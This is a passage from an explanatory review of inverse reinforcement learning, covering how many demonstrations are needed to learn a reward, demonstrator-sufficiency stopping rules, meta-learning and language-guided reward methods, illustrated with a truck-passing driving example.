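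### Learning from drivers who are all flawed

Most of these methods assume that the demonstrator is optimal or makes mistakes according to a known formula. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop both assumptions. They ask instead for a number $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, an upper limit on how much value that person's behaviour loses compared with the best policy. A reward stays in the *feasible set* only if it respects every limit:

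$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_R - V^{\pi_k}_R \ \le\ \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Suppose one driver always stays behind the truck, another always passes close to it, and an instructor vouches that neither loses more than 1 per encounter. The table shows how much each driver would lose under four candidate weightings.

| Weights | Loss from staying | Loss from passing close | Within both limits? |
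|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0 | 4 | No |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| (3, −1) | 3 | 0 | No |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Two candidate rewards remain. The wide pass is optimal under both, though it ties with the close pass under (2, −1). The learner has found a good manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated. A maximum-entropy learner would have trouble here because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including habitual mistakes.

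Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. The set is certain to shrink if a new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their declared limit, in situations the others never reached. They also bounded how badly the true optimal policy could score under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are tight. A second result requires only that the flawed demonstrators vary enough to rule out each wrong reward, even if none of them is near-optimal. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods have a large error even though the bound for the feasible set is arbitrarily small. In experiments in a grid world and in language model fine-tuning, the results agreed with the theory and the method beat the baselines. The experiments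 did not involve robots or drivers.

The limits are hard to set in practice. If the instructor sets them too generously, the constraints exclude very little, but limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, in which case the theorems no longer apply. Judging how much value a driver loses also seems to require some idea of what good driving is worth, which is what IRL is meant to learn. Even correct limits leave some of the original ambiguity. For example, weights of zero pass both tests in the table, because no driver can lose value when every reward is zero. The method therefore needs another rule for choosing one reward from the set, and Kim and colleagues adapt the idea behind the centroids to provide one.

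## How many demonstrations are enough?

The number of demonstrations needed depends on their purpose. A psychologist who studies drivers wants to know the reward itself, while a carmaker wants a policy with low *regret*, meaning that its value under the driver's true reward is close to that of the best possible policy. Bajgar and colleagues treat these as separate objectives. Once a learner knows that one action beats another in some state, it can choose correctly between them without knowing by how much.

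### Knowing the reward and acting well

In the truck problem, the wide pass is best whenever the penalty on closeness is between half the weight on time saved and the full weight. Drivers with weights of (3, −2) and (4, −3) both pass wide, so a robot that cannot tell them apart still has zero regret with either. Many rewards usually lead to the same choice, so learning a good policy tends to take fewer demonstrations than estimating the reward well.

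This advantage shrinks as the situations become more varied. Suppose a new gap offers one unit of time for 1.4 units of closeness. Taking it scores 0.2 with the weights (3, −2) and −0.2 with (4, −3), so the robot now has to know which weights the driver has. In simulated grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues found that when the robot could start from only two squares, the demonstrations that reduced regret fastest were not the ones that revealed most about the reward. The difference mostly disappeared when the robot could start anywhere, and demonstrations chosen for either purpose did about equally well at both.

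### Guarantees that hold for any driver

The oldest guarantees concern regret. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, so it needs enough trajectories to estimate those averages. The required number follows in four steps:

1. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total over a trajectory lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that the average over $m$ trajectories misses the true mean by more than $t$. That chance is at most $2\exp(-2mt^2(1-\gamma)^2)$.
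3. With $k$ features and a weight vector of length at most 1, errors below $t$ in every feature add up to an error below $\sqrt{k}\,t$ in the value.
4. Half of the permitted loss $\epsilon$ covers this sampling error, and the other half covers the algorithm's own tolerance. The total chance of failure across all the features must stay below $\delta$.

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

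With four features, a discount factor of 0.95, a permitted loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 1,624,056 demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) reports this number for a set of small grid worlds, and 3,654,126 for Syed and Schapire's 2007 bound. That bound has a constant 9 in place of the leading factor $k$ in Abbeel and Ng's, so it is smaller only when there are more than nine features.

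Abbeel and Ng learned each driving style from a single trajectory. The bound is much larger because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of trajectory totals between 0 and 20, while one driver's trips mostly resemble each other. The bound also scales with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations.

The comparison with newer methods is a little unfair to the old bounds. The 0.1 in the formula is an amount of raw value, whereas Trinh and colleagues set their threshold as a fraction of the gap in value between the best policy and a random one. If that gap is 5 units, a tenth of it is 0.5, and the formula then requires 64,963 demonstrations, which is still more than any driver will provide.

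### Experts who never make mistakes

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) derives a minimum amount of data that any algorithm would need. It constructs a family of problems that look almost alike but need different rewards. A learner that has seen too few transitions from state to state cannot distinguish between them. The minimum number of transitions grows in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of states. With 100 states, a learner that has seen fewer than about 47 transitions gets the problem wrong at least half the time. Their earlier paper, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), showed that on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ transitions are enough, where $k$ is the number of actions.

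These samples teach the learner how the environment responds to actions. They are not human demonstrations, because the learner already has the expert's policy. A robot can often collect such samples alone, which saves human time.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) separates two sources of error in estimating the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. One is misjudging the environment, and the other is misjudging the expert. If the expert always takes the same optimal action in a given state, observing that action once in each state removes the second source of error.

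Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then proved how many samples the hardest problems require. For an environment whose rules do not change over time, the number of queries to the environment is at least

$$\frac{1}{512}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac{S}{5}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an attempt, and $\epsilon$ the permitted error in the rewards. A simple strategy that samples every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 97% confidence, the formula gives about 680,000 queries. The expert, by contrast, has to demonstrate 100 actions, one per state.

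The learner needs more demonstrations if the expert varies between equally good actions, because the demonstrations must then include every action the expert uses. If the expert takes each of them at least 10% of the time, the bound for 100 states and 95% confidence is about 710 demonstrated actions. This bound grows without limit as the rarest action becomes rarer.

All of these results assume that the expert never takes a suboptimal action. Under that assumption, a single careless lane change counts as proof that changing lanes was optimal. Many reward functions fit even the full number of demonstrations, so the demonstrations do not identify what the person wants.

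Bajgar and colleagues describe their own bound as the first for active IRL with noisy experts. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and ask for a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that its regret stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as the robot has no such policy, there is some state where one more demonstration should bring at least a certain minimum of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gives a limit on the number of demonstrations:

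$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the initial uncertainty. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrated actions. In the team's simulations with the same grid size and β, a variant of the method met the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ targets within 50 demonstrated actions. The theorem guarantees that learning will finish, but its limit is too large to be useful for planning data collection.

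### Looking less far ahead

When demonstrations are scarce, a designer can also reduce the number of behaviours the learner has to tell apart. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by lowering the discount factor, so that the learner looks less far ahead. Most IRL algorithms use the discount factor the expert is assumed to have, but Xu and colleagues found that a smaller one often gives a policy closer to the expert's.

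A learner that looks further ahead can overfit more easily. If a driver moves left and the learner looks only a few seconds ahead, it has to explain the move by something nearby, such as a truck. A learner that looks several minutes ahead can also explain it by an invented reward at some distant point on the road. Xu and colleagues considered rewards that favour one fixed action in each state and proved that the number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, that number rises from one at a discount factor of 0 to more than $10^{49}$ as the factor approaches 1.

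A shorter horizon has a cost, because the robot then ignores consequences that the expert cared about. The main theorem adds the two effects. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in value is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrated actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal, $\gamma_0$ the expert's discount factor and $\gamma$ the learner's. The left term is the overfitting error, which grows with $\gamma$. The right term is the cost of short-sightedness, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$.

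The theorem explains the trade-off, but its bound is too loose to set the horizon. With 100 demonstrated actions in a 100-state world, $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the bound's two terms add up to at least 127, even though no policy can lose more than 100. Xu and colleagues therefore choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation. They learn a reward from 80% of the demonstrated actions under each of 20 discount factors, and keep the factor whose policy best predicts the other 20%.

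The experiments used four kinds of grid task and two older algorithms, one based on linear programming and the other on maximum entropy. The expert's discount factor was 0.99. The best factor for the learner was lower, meaning a shorter horizon, in every task and with every amount of data, and cross-validation came close to finding it. With very few demonstrations, the best horizon was long, because the learner had to extrapolate to many states it had never seen. It became shorter with a moderate amount of data and then longer again. Shortening the horizon when there are fewer demonstrations is therefore a poor rule for someone with only a handful. Cross-validation is also least reliable in that case, since holding out a fifth of five demonstrated actions leaves only one to validate on.

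### A robot that decides when to stop

Worst-case formulas set the number of demonstrations before any are given. A robot can instead use the demonstrations it already has to assess whether it needs more. Trinh and colleagues define the stopping point, *demonstration sufficiency*, as the point at which the robot can conclude with a specified confidence level $\alpha$ that its regret is below a specified threshold $\epsilon$.

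Raw regret is hard to interpret, because doubling every reward doubles it. Trinh and colleagues divide it by the regret of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\text{robot}}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

A value of 0 means that the robot's policy is optimal under reward $R$, and 1 means that it is no better than random. The robot does not know the true reward, so it calculates this number for many plausible ones:

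1. It receives a demonstration and updates its posterior over rewards, using the Boltzmann-rational model.
2. It finds the most probable reward and computes the best policy for it. This is the policy it would use if the teaching stopped now.
3. It draws a large number of rewards from the posterior.
4. For each one, it computes the values of its own policy, of the best policy and of a random policy, and from these the normalised regret.
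5. It sorts the regrets and finds the level that 95% of the posterior lies below. Financial analysts call this level the 95% *value-at-risk*.
6. If a cautious estimate of that level is at or below the threshold, the robot stops. Otherwise it requests another demonstration.

The truck problem is small enough to do this without sampling. This example uses the three candidate weightings from before, with β = 1, and a robot that passes wide.

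| Weights | Best score | Score of the wide pass | Average score at random | Normalised regret | Posterior after 1 wide pass | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0 | −1 | −1.67 | 0.60 | 28% | 2% |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 45% | 96% |
| (3, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 27% | 2% |

After one demonstration, there is a 55% probability that the robot's policy is suboptimal, and the 95% value-at-risk is 0.75. The value-at-risk drops to zero at the eighth wide pass, when the probability of the moderate weights first exceeds 95%, and the robot stops collecting demonstrations. If the driver's true weights are (3, −2), which are not in the table, stopping was still correct, because the robot has the right policy even though it inferred the wrong reward.

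### How many sampled rewards the robot needs

In a realistic problem the robot has only a sample of rewards from the posterior, and the sample may miss the bad ones. If the robot draws 100 rewards and sorts the regrets from lowest to highest, the 95th regret will underestimate the 95% value-at-risk more often than not.

Each sampled regret has a 5% chance of lying above the true value-at-risk. The 95th number is high enough only if at least six of the 100 samples lie above that level, since the 95th to the 100th must all do so. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, and the same reasoning applies to every other position:

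| Position in the sorted list | Samples that must lie above the true level | Chance that this position is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 6 | 38% |
| 97th | 4 | 74% |
| 98th | 3 | 88% |
| 99th | 2 | 96% |

To be 95% sure, the robot has to use the 99th regret. Suppose the 95th regret is 0.18, the 99th is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.3. The robot would end the lesson if it used the 95th, the obvious estimate, but because it uses the 99th, it requests another demonstration.

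With more samples, the bound can be closer to the 95% point. With 1,000 sampled rewards, the 962nd-lowest regret is high enough. With fewer than 59, even the highest regret gives no valid bound at this confidence. Drawing more samples takes computing time but no human time. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but the samplers used for Bayesian IRL move from one reward to a similar one, so 100 consecutive samples contain less information than 100 independent ones.

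Trinh and colleagues also offer a version for robots that already have a safe but mediocre policy. The robot stops collecting demonstrations once it estimates with high confidence that its new policy improves on the old one by a set percentage, such as 20%. This suits an owner who wants a better policy more than a near-optimal one. But the percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, so it is harder to compare between tasks.

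### Tests with simulated and human teachers

In simulated 5-by-5 grid worlds with four features, the bounds on regret were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six. Each demonstration was one action in one state, so five or six of them contain far less data than five or six drives. In almost every world, the true regret was below the bound.

The team then compared the method with two simpler stopping rules. With the *convergence* rule, the robot stops when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. With the *validation* rule, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy predicts them all. The tests used a grid world, a simple driving game, a lunar lander and a task where the robot must avoid a pit of lava.

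The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret bound in the grid world and the driving game but more in the lander and lava tasks, and it often stopped the robot too early. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations all carried the same information, as repeated wide passes would. The validation rule was about as accurate as the regret bound, with no statistically significant difference, but it needed more demonstrations in all four tasks, partly because it sets some of them aside.

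Trinh and colleagues also replaced some of the simulated demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The robot's judgement about when to stop remained over 95% accurate until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False stops, in which the robot declares itself ready too soon, stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the share of suboptimal ones increased. This may be a weakness, since a robot with a less reliable teacher ought to need more evidence.

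Eleven people from a university campus used a web page to teach the robot in the grid world and the driving game, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. The threshold on normalised regret was 0.3. In the grid world, participants tried to teach a reward function that the researchers showed them. In the driving game, they wrote their own, for example by scoring the three lanes, collisions and dirt patches.

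| | Regret bound | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States demonstrated, grid world | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| States demonstrated, driving game | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| User rating out of 5, grid world | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| User rating out of 5, driving game | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The saving in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, which supports the claim that people could stop earlier. The differences in ratings were not significant, so the study found no sign that people liked the result less. With 11 participants, though, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings in either direction. In the grid world, 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal, as were 8% in the driving game, and both rates are within the range that the robot tolerated in simulation. The participants also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated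 teachers, perhaps because they chose more informative ones. In separate simulations, the robot saved about another 13% by choosing the states itself.

### What the stopping rule takes for granted

The robot's confidence is only as accurate as its model of the teacher. The reliability parameter β has an especially strong effect, and the robot has to assume a value for it. In the truck problem, when the driver makes the same wide pass every time, the robot stops after one pass if it assumes β = 5, after eight if it assumes β = 1, and after 33 if it assumes β = 0.5. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage to estimate the teacher's reliability before teaching starts, but they did not test one.

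They also assume that the robot and the person use the same features. If the robot lacks a feature that matters to the driver, such as wetness, further demonstrations will only make it more confident in the wrong explanation. The value-at-risk does not protect against this, because the robot computes it from the same posterior. In the simulations, the demonstrations came from a reward built on the robot's own features, so the good match between bounds and true regret isn't evidence of how well the method works when a feature is missing.

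The method also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 sampled rewards, each new demonstration requires solving 1,000 planning problems and evaluating two policies under each reward, in addition to the sampler's own planning. This is feasible in a small grid. A car has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so "22% of states" has no direct equivalent on the road, and even in the driving game the car could only go straight, turn left or turn right.

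More recent work has improved the theory but done less to relax these assumptions. Bajgar and colleagues use almost the same criterion, a high posterior probability of low regret, but apply it when choosing demonstrations. They too assume a known β and a finite set of states.

### Enough for one road, or for others

The stopping rule limits regret only in the environment for which the robot computed it. A robot that has to act in a different environment needs to know more about the reward, and more demonstrations in the original one may not help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments are enough to make the reward transfer to any other environment. With demonstrations from one environment, their guarantee covers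 only small changes to it.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a count of demonstrations. They assume that the expert is noisy in a known way and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They divide the possible errors in the weights into those that would change the expert's behaviour somewhere in the available environments and those that would not. Errors of the second kind remain no matter how many demonstrations the robot sees.

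For the errors that demonstrations can correct, regret falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving it therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under the older theory. This is because a noisy expert's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, and near the true weights the loss in value grows with the square of the error in the weights. That error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories.

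The team tested this in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. They gave every learner 100 trajectories and measured its worst regret across 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments all differed strongly, worst regret was 0.18 for a learner that saw only one of them and 0.03 for a learner that cycled through all ten. When some training environments were nearly alike and others unusual, cycling helped much less, lowering worst regret from 0.24 to 0.20.

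Even with this theory, a laboratory cannot work out in advance how many demonstrations it needs. The guarantee holds only after a warm-up period whose length depends on the reward that the robot has yet to learn. Villin and colleagues set the warm-up at a third of the budget, but in their tests the robot often did better without one.

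## What can stand in for missing demonstrations?

A few demonstrations can mislead a learner when an irrelevant property happens to change along with the one the person cares about. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who guides a robot arm around a laptop while the arm carries a mug. The person may want to protect the laptop, but the same movement would also make sense if they wanted the arm to stay close to somebody at the desk or preferred curved paths. A learner that rewards the wrong property has learned a *spurious correlation*.

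Demonstrations in more varied situations would distinguish between the reward functions that could explain the demonstrator's behavior. When these are too hard to collect, the learner needs outside knowledge, which someone usually has to produce too.

### How an irrelevant property earns a reward

Suppose all the recordings of a driver passing trucks come from one road, where each extra unit of room from the truck brings the car one unit closer to the central barrier. The driver cares only about room, with a weight of 2. Any two weights for room and closeness to the barrier that add up to 2 fit the recordings equally well, and a learner that penalises large weights will assign 1 to each.

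On a wider road, the car meets a truck in the middle lane. It can pass on the side away from the barrier, with two units of room, or between the truck and the barrier, with one unit of room and two units of closeness to the barrier. The driver would score these options 4 and 2, but under the learned reward they score 2 and 3, so the car passes beside the barrier. More recordings from the original road would not have prevented this.

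Other correlations are coincidences, and more data does remove those. Suppose the learner records 20 irrelevant yes-or-no details about each truck, such as whether it is white, each as random as a coin flip. If the driver meets five trucks and either passes or waits each time, there is a 72% chance that at least one detail matches the driver's choices perfectly or is their exact opposite. With ten trucks, the chance falls to 4%.

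Early IRL methods kept the problem small by using a short list of hand-picked features. Neural networks can learn a reward directly from positions or images, but these inputs contain many more details that the reward could wrongly depend on. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner must identify which features are relevant before it can learn how they affect the reward, and that people often struggle to convey this in a few demonstrations. Demonstrators may also neglect something that matters, which *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) attributes to mental load or the physical difficulty of moving the robot.

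### Learning from other tasks

Nobody can demonstrate how to open every type of door, but demonstrations with some doors should make it easier to learn about the next one. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It searches for a starting reward that a few demonstrations of a new task can quickly correct:

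1. Start with some parameters $\theta$ for a neural network that computes the reward.
2. For each training task, adjust $\theta$ by a small number of maximum-entropy IRL steps on a few of its demonstrations.
3. Test how probable the adjusted reward makes other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Change $\theta$ so that these tests go better on average, and repeat.

With one adjustment step of size $\alpha$, the algorithm minimises

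$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{test}}_i\Big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{train}}_i(\theta)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is low when the reward makes the demonstrations of task $i$ probable. The starting point acts as a prior, because one or two steps can only reach rewards near it.

The truck problem shows why the starting weights matter. If the learner starts with weights of zero on time saved and closeness and takes one step of size 0.5 after a single demonstration of a wide pass, its weights become (0, −0.17). These make staying behind the truck the best option, although the driver passed it. If training on earlier tasks has instead set the starting weights to (3, −1), which favour the close pass, the same demonstration and step size give (2.67, −1.69), and the wide pass becomes the best option.

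Xu, Ratner and colleagues report that their method learned rewards from raw images in two domains with substantially less data than existing methods. The method assumes the new task comes from the same family as the training tasks, and it needs someone to sort the training demonstrations by task.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, a method that does not need demonstrations sorted by task. It trains one network to summarise a demonstration as a short code, and another to compute a reward from the state, the action and the code. In a navigation task, the code might represent the destination. The second network could learn one average reward for all tasks without using the code, so the training objective includes a term that makes the code recoverable from the behaviour that the reward produces. For a new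 but similar task, PEMIRL infers the code, and therefore the reward, from one demonstration. The team tested it in simulated mazes and on simulated robots, including an arm that pushed objects.

Meta-IRL needs recordings of the training tasks, and the learner must also practise or plan in each task's environment. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that rebuilding many differently furnished rooms for practice would be difficult, even if recordings of robots cleaning them exist. Their method, MPG, uses recordings of the related tasks but practises only on the new one.

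### Recognising good behaviour and finding the way back to it

MPG builds its reward from two neural networks. One is a *discriminator*, which takes a demonstration and a single state and action, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would have been in that state and acted that way. Liu and Zhang train it on pairs of a demonstration and an action, which are positive examples if both come from the same task and negative examples otherwise. The robot's own attempts also count as negative examples. Because the discriminator has to work across many tasks, it should learn what expert behaviour has in common when the objects and furniture are in different places.

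A discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that is doing badly, since every nearby action looks equally wrong. The other network, the *proximity function* $p(s)$, estimates how many steps separate a state from the states that experts visit. It obeys two rules:

$$p(s) = 0 \ \text{ in expert states}, \qquad p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta \ \text{ for every step the robot has taken}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the cost of one step. Training pushes $p$ as high as these rules allow. If the robot has found a three-step and a five-step route back to the demonstrated path, the shorter one caps $p$ at $3\zeta$, so the network measures the shortest known route. MPG also treats some of the robot's own states as expert states if the discriminator's confidence in them is at least 80% or 90%.

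The full reward adds the discriminator's output $d$ to the progress made in each step:

$$R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Liu and Zhang used $\lambda = 100$ and $\zeta = 0.001$, so a step towards the expert's states earns a reward of about 0.1, compared with up to 1 for behaving like the expert.

They tested MPG on nine simulated tasks with varying starting positions, and in most of them the objects moved too. The last column of the table gives the best result from nine other methods on each task.

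| Task | Demonstrations of the task | Demonstrations of related tasks | MPG success | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 600 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Block stacking | 25 | 600 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 2,000 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Lock door | 10 | 2,000 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Unlock door | 5 | 2,000 | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Slide plate back | 5 | 2,000 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Open door | 2 | 2,000 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
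| Pull lever | 25 | 2,000 | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Press button behind wall | 10 | 2,000 | 90.5% | 69.0% |

MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points above the best other method for each task. This comparison is demanding because no single other method was the best on every task. Some results for individual tasks are uncertain because each comes from five training runs. For locking the door, the 95% interval is 57.6% plus or minus 31.8 points, so MPG's lead on that task is weak evidence that it works better.

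PEMIRL averaged only 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the fixed training budget, which was too small for meta-learning. The test also put PEMIRL at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it is designed to adapt to many tasks rather than master one, and because it started without the cloned policy that the other methods had.

When Liu and Zhang removed the related demonstrations, performance in most environments fell to about the level of the proximity function alone. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four raised the success rate, but increasing it from four to eight did not.

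Whether this saves human effort depends on who recorded the related tasks, and why. In these experiments, planners and scripts generated every demonstration. If a laboratory had to record the 2,000 related demonstrations by hand, and would otherwise have needed 200 for each new task, it would have to reuse the dataset many times to save effort. The seven tasks that shared this dataset used about nine demonstrations each, so the laboratory would save about 191 per task and break even at its eleventh new task. If the recordings already existed for some other reason, it would save effort from the first new task.

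MPG also needs a lot of practice, typically 7 to 12 million simulated steps per training run. At ten steps per second, 7 million steps would take a real arm eight days. MPG also doesn't produce a reward that a different robot could use later. Its two networks learn alongside the policy, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the result cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch. MPG can learn a task from few demonstrations, but it gives up much of the transferability that made rewards attractive.

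### Saying what matters

A sentence of instruction can resolve an ambiguity that would remain after many demonstrations. If the driver on the road with the barrier says "keep well clear of trucks", a learner that can interpret the instruction can drop the barrier from its reward function.

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, uses a language model to identify which parts of the state matter for an instruction. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers that give the gripper's position and rotation and the positions of the table, laptop and person. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct *mask* has 1s for the six numbers that locate the gripper and the laptop, and 0s for the other 13.

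The simplest way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But a language model that wrongly rules out the laptop's position then makes it impossible to learn about the laptop. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\Big|R(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - R(s\mid \ell)\Big|$$

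Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $m_j$ is the mark for number $j$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to that number. The penalty grows if changing a number marked irrelevant changes the reward. Strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mark. On the road with the barrier, the penalty would push the barrier's weight towards zero, and the weight on room would have to rise to 2 to explain the driving.

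In simulation, a preference could favour, oppose or ignore each of five properties, such as distance from the person's face, giving 242 possible preferences. The team trained one reward network on 40 of these and adapted it to 30 new ones. They then measured how often it picked the trajectory with the higher true reward from a pair. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. To match it, the same network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and the version that set numbers to zero needed up to 33% more.

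The network without masks also received the instructions as an ordinary input, so the 4.7-fold saving measures the added benefit of using them to rule things out. It does not show how either network compares with a learner that had no language.

Real instructions are often vague, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". For these cases, Hwang and colleagues give another language model, GPT-5, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it which instruction would explain the difference. If the person's path bends away from the table, the model should output "Stay away from the table". When several readings are plausible, it can return all of them.

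In a test with six simple preferences, the clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Clarification also improved the masks. Of the details the model marked as relevant, 53% were relevant when the instructions were vague, 71% after clarification, and 79% when the instructions were clear from the start. The best reward networks used both clarification and masks. This result is slightly inflated, because the team ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run.

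For the test on a real arm, two experts moved the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The team then used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories for preferences that were not in its training data. Masks from the language model lowered the regret of these choices by 44.8% compared with using no masks, and perfect masks lowered it by 59.4%. According to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, the arm also wiped a table while staying close to it, and handed over a bag of chips while keeping its distance from a person.

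A new user of this robot may need to provide only a sentence. Two experts did most of the work by giving 1,200 demonstrations, which every later user can share. An engineer also had to decide what the 19 numbers would represent, and a mask can only choose among those.

### Writing the reward as a program

Language models can also write the reward as code, as in *Eureka* and *Text2Reward*, but these systems generally need exact object positions and a lot of practice in simulation. *ELEMENTAL* (2025) combines language with visual demonstrations and uses IRL to balance the feature weights. It reports 42.3% better task success than earlier work.

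Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, go furthest in reducing the number of demonstrations for the reward. Their system, FLORA, learns a reward program from five videos of a task, in four stages:

1. It tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions, and expresses their motion relative to an object. The colour of the box and the position of the camera then matter much less.
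2. A language model, GPT-4.1, divides the task into stages and writes several candidate programs. Each one converts the tracked motion into a progress score.
3. A numerical search tunes the constants in each program, such as how close the gripper must be before it counts as touching the lid. A good program identifies the stages correctly, and its score rises steadily through a successful demonstration.
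4. The language model sees the best programs, their scores and plots of their output, and writes improved versions. The search tunes the constants on 60% of the demonstrations and keeps the rest to check whether the program generalises.

FLORA turns the progress score into a reward by potential-based shaping, so the robot earns the change in its score at each step. In long tasks, this can leave a robot with little reward for progress it later loses. If a robot raises its score to 0.9 by lifting and carrying an object, then drops the object and the score falls to 0.1, it has earned only 0.1 in total, as much as a robot that barely touched the object. FLORA therefore adds bonuses for milestones, which the robot keeps even if it later fails. With ten milestones worth 0.1 each, the two attempts would earn 1.0 and 0.2, if discounting is negligible.

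Xu, Sun and colleagues prove that the shaping and the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged when attempts have no time limit. If an attempt stops while the robot still holds its bonuses, the bonuses do not cancel. This is why they help, but it also means the guarantee does not cover that case.

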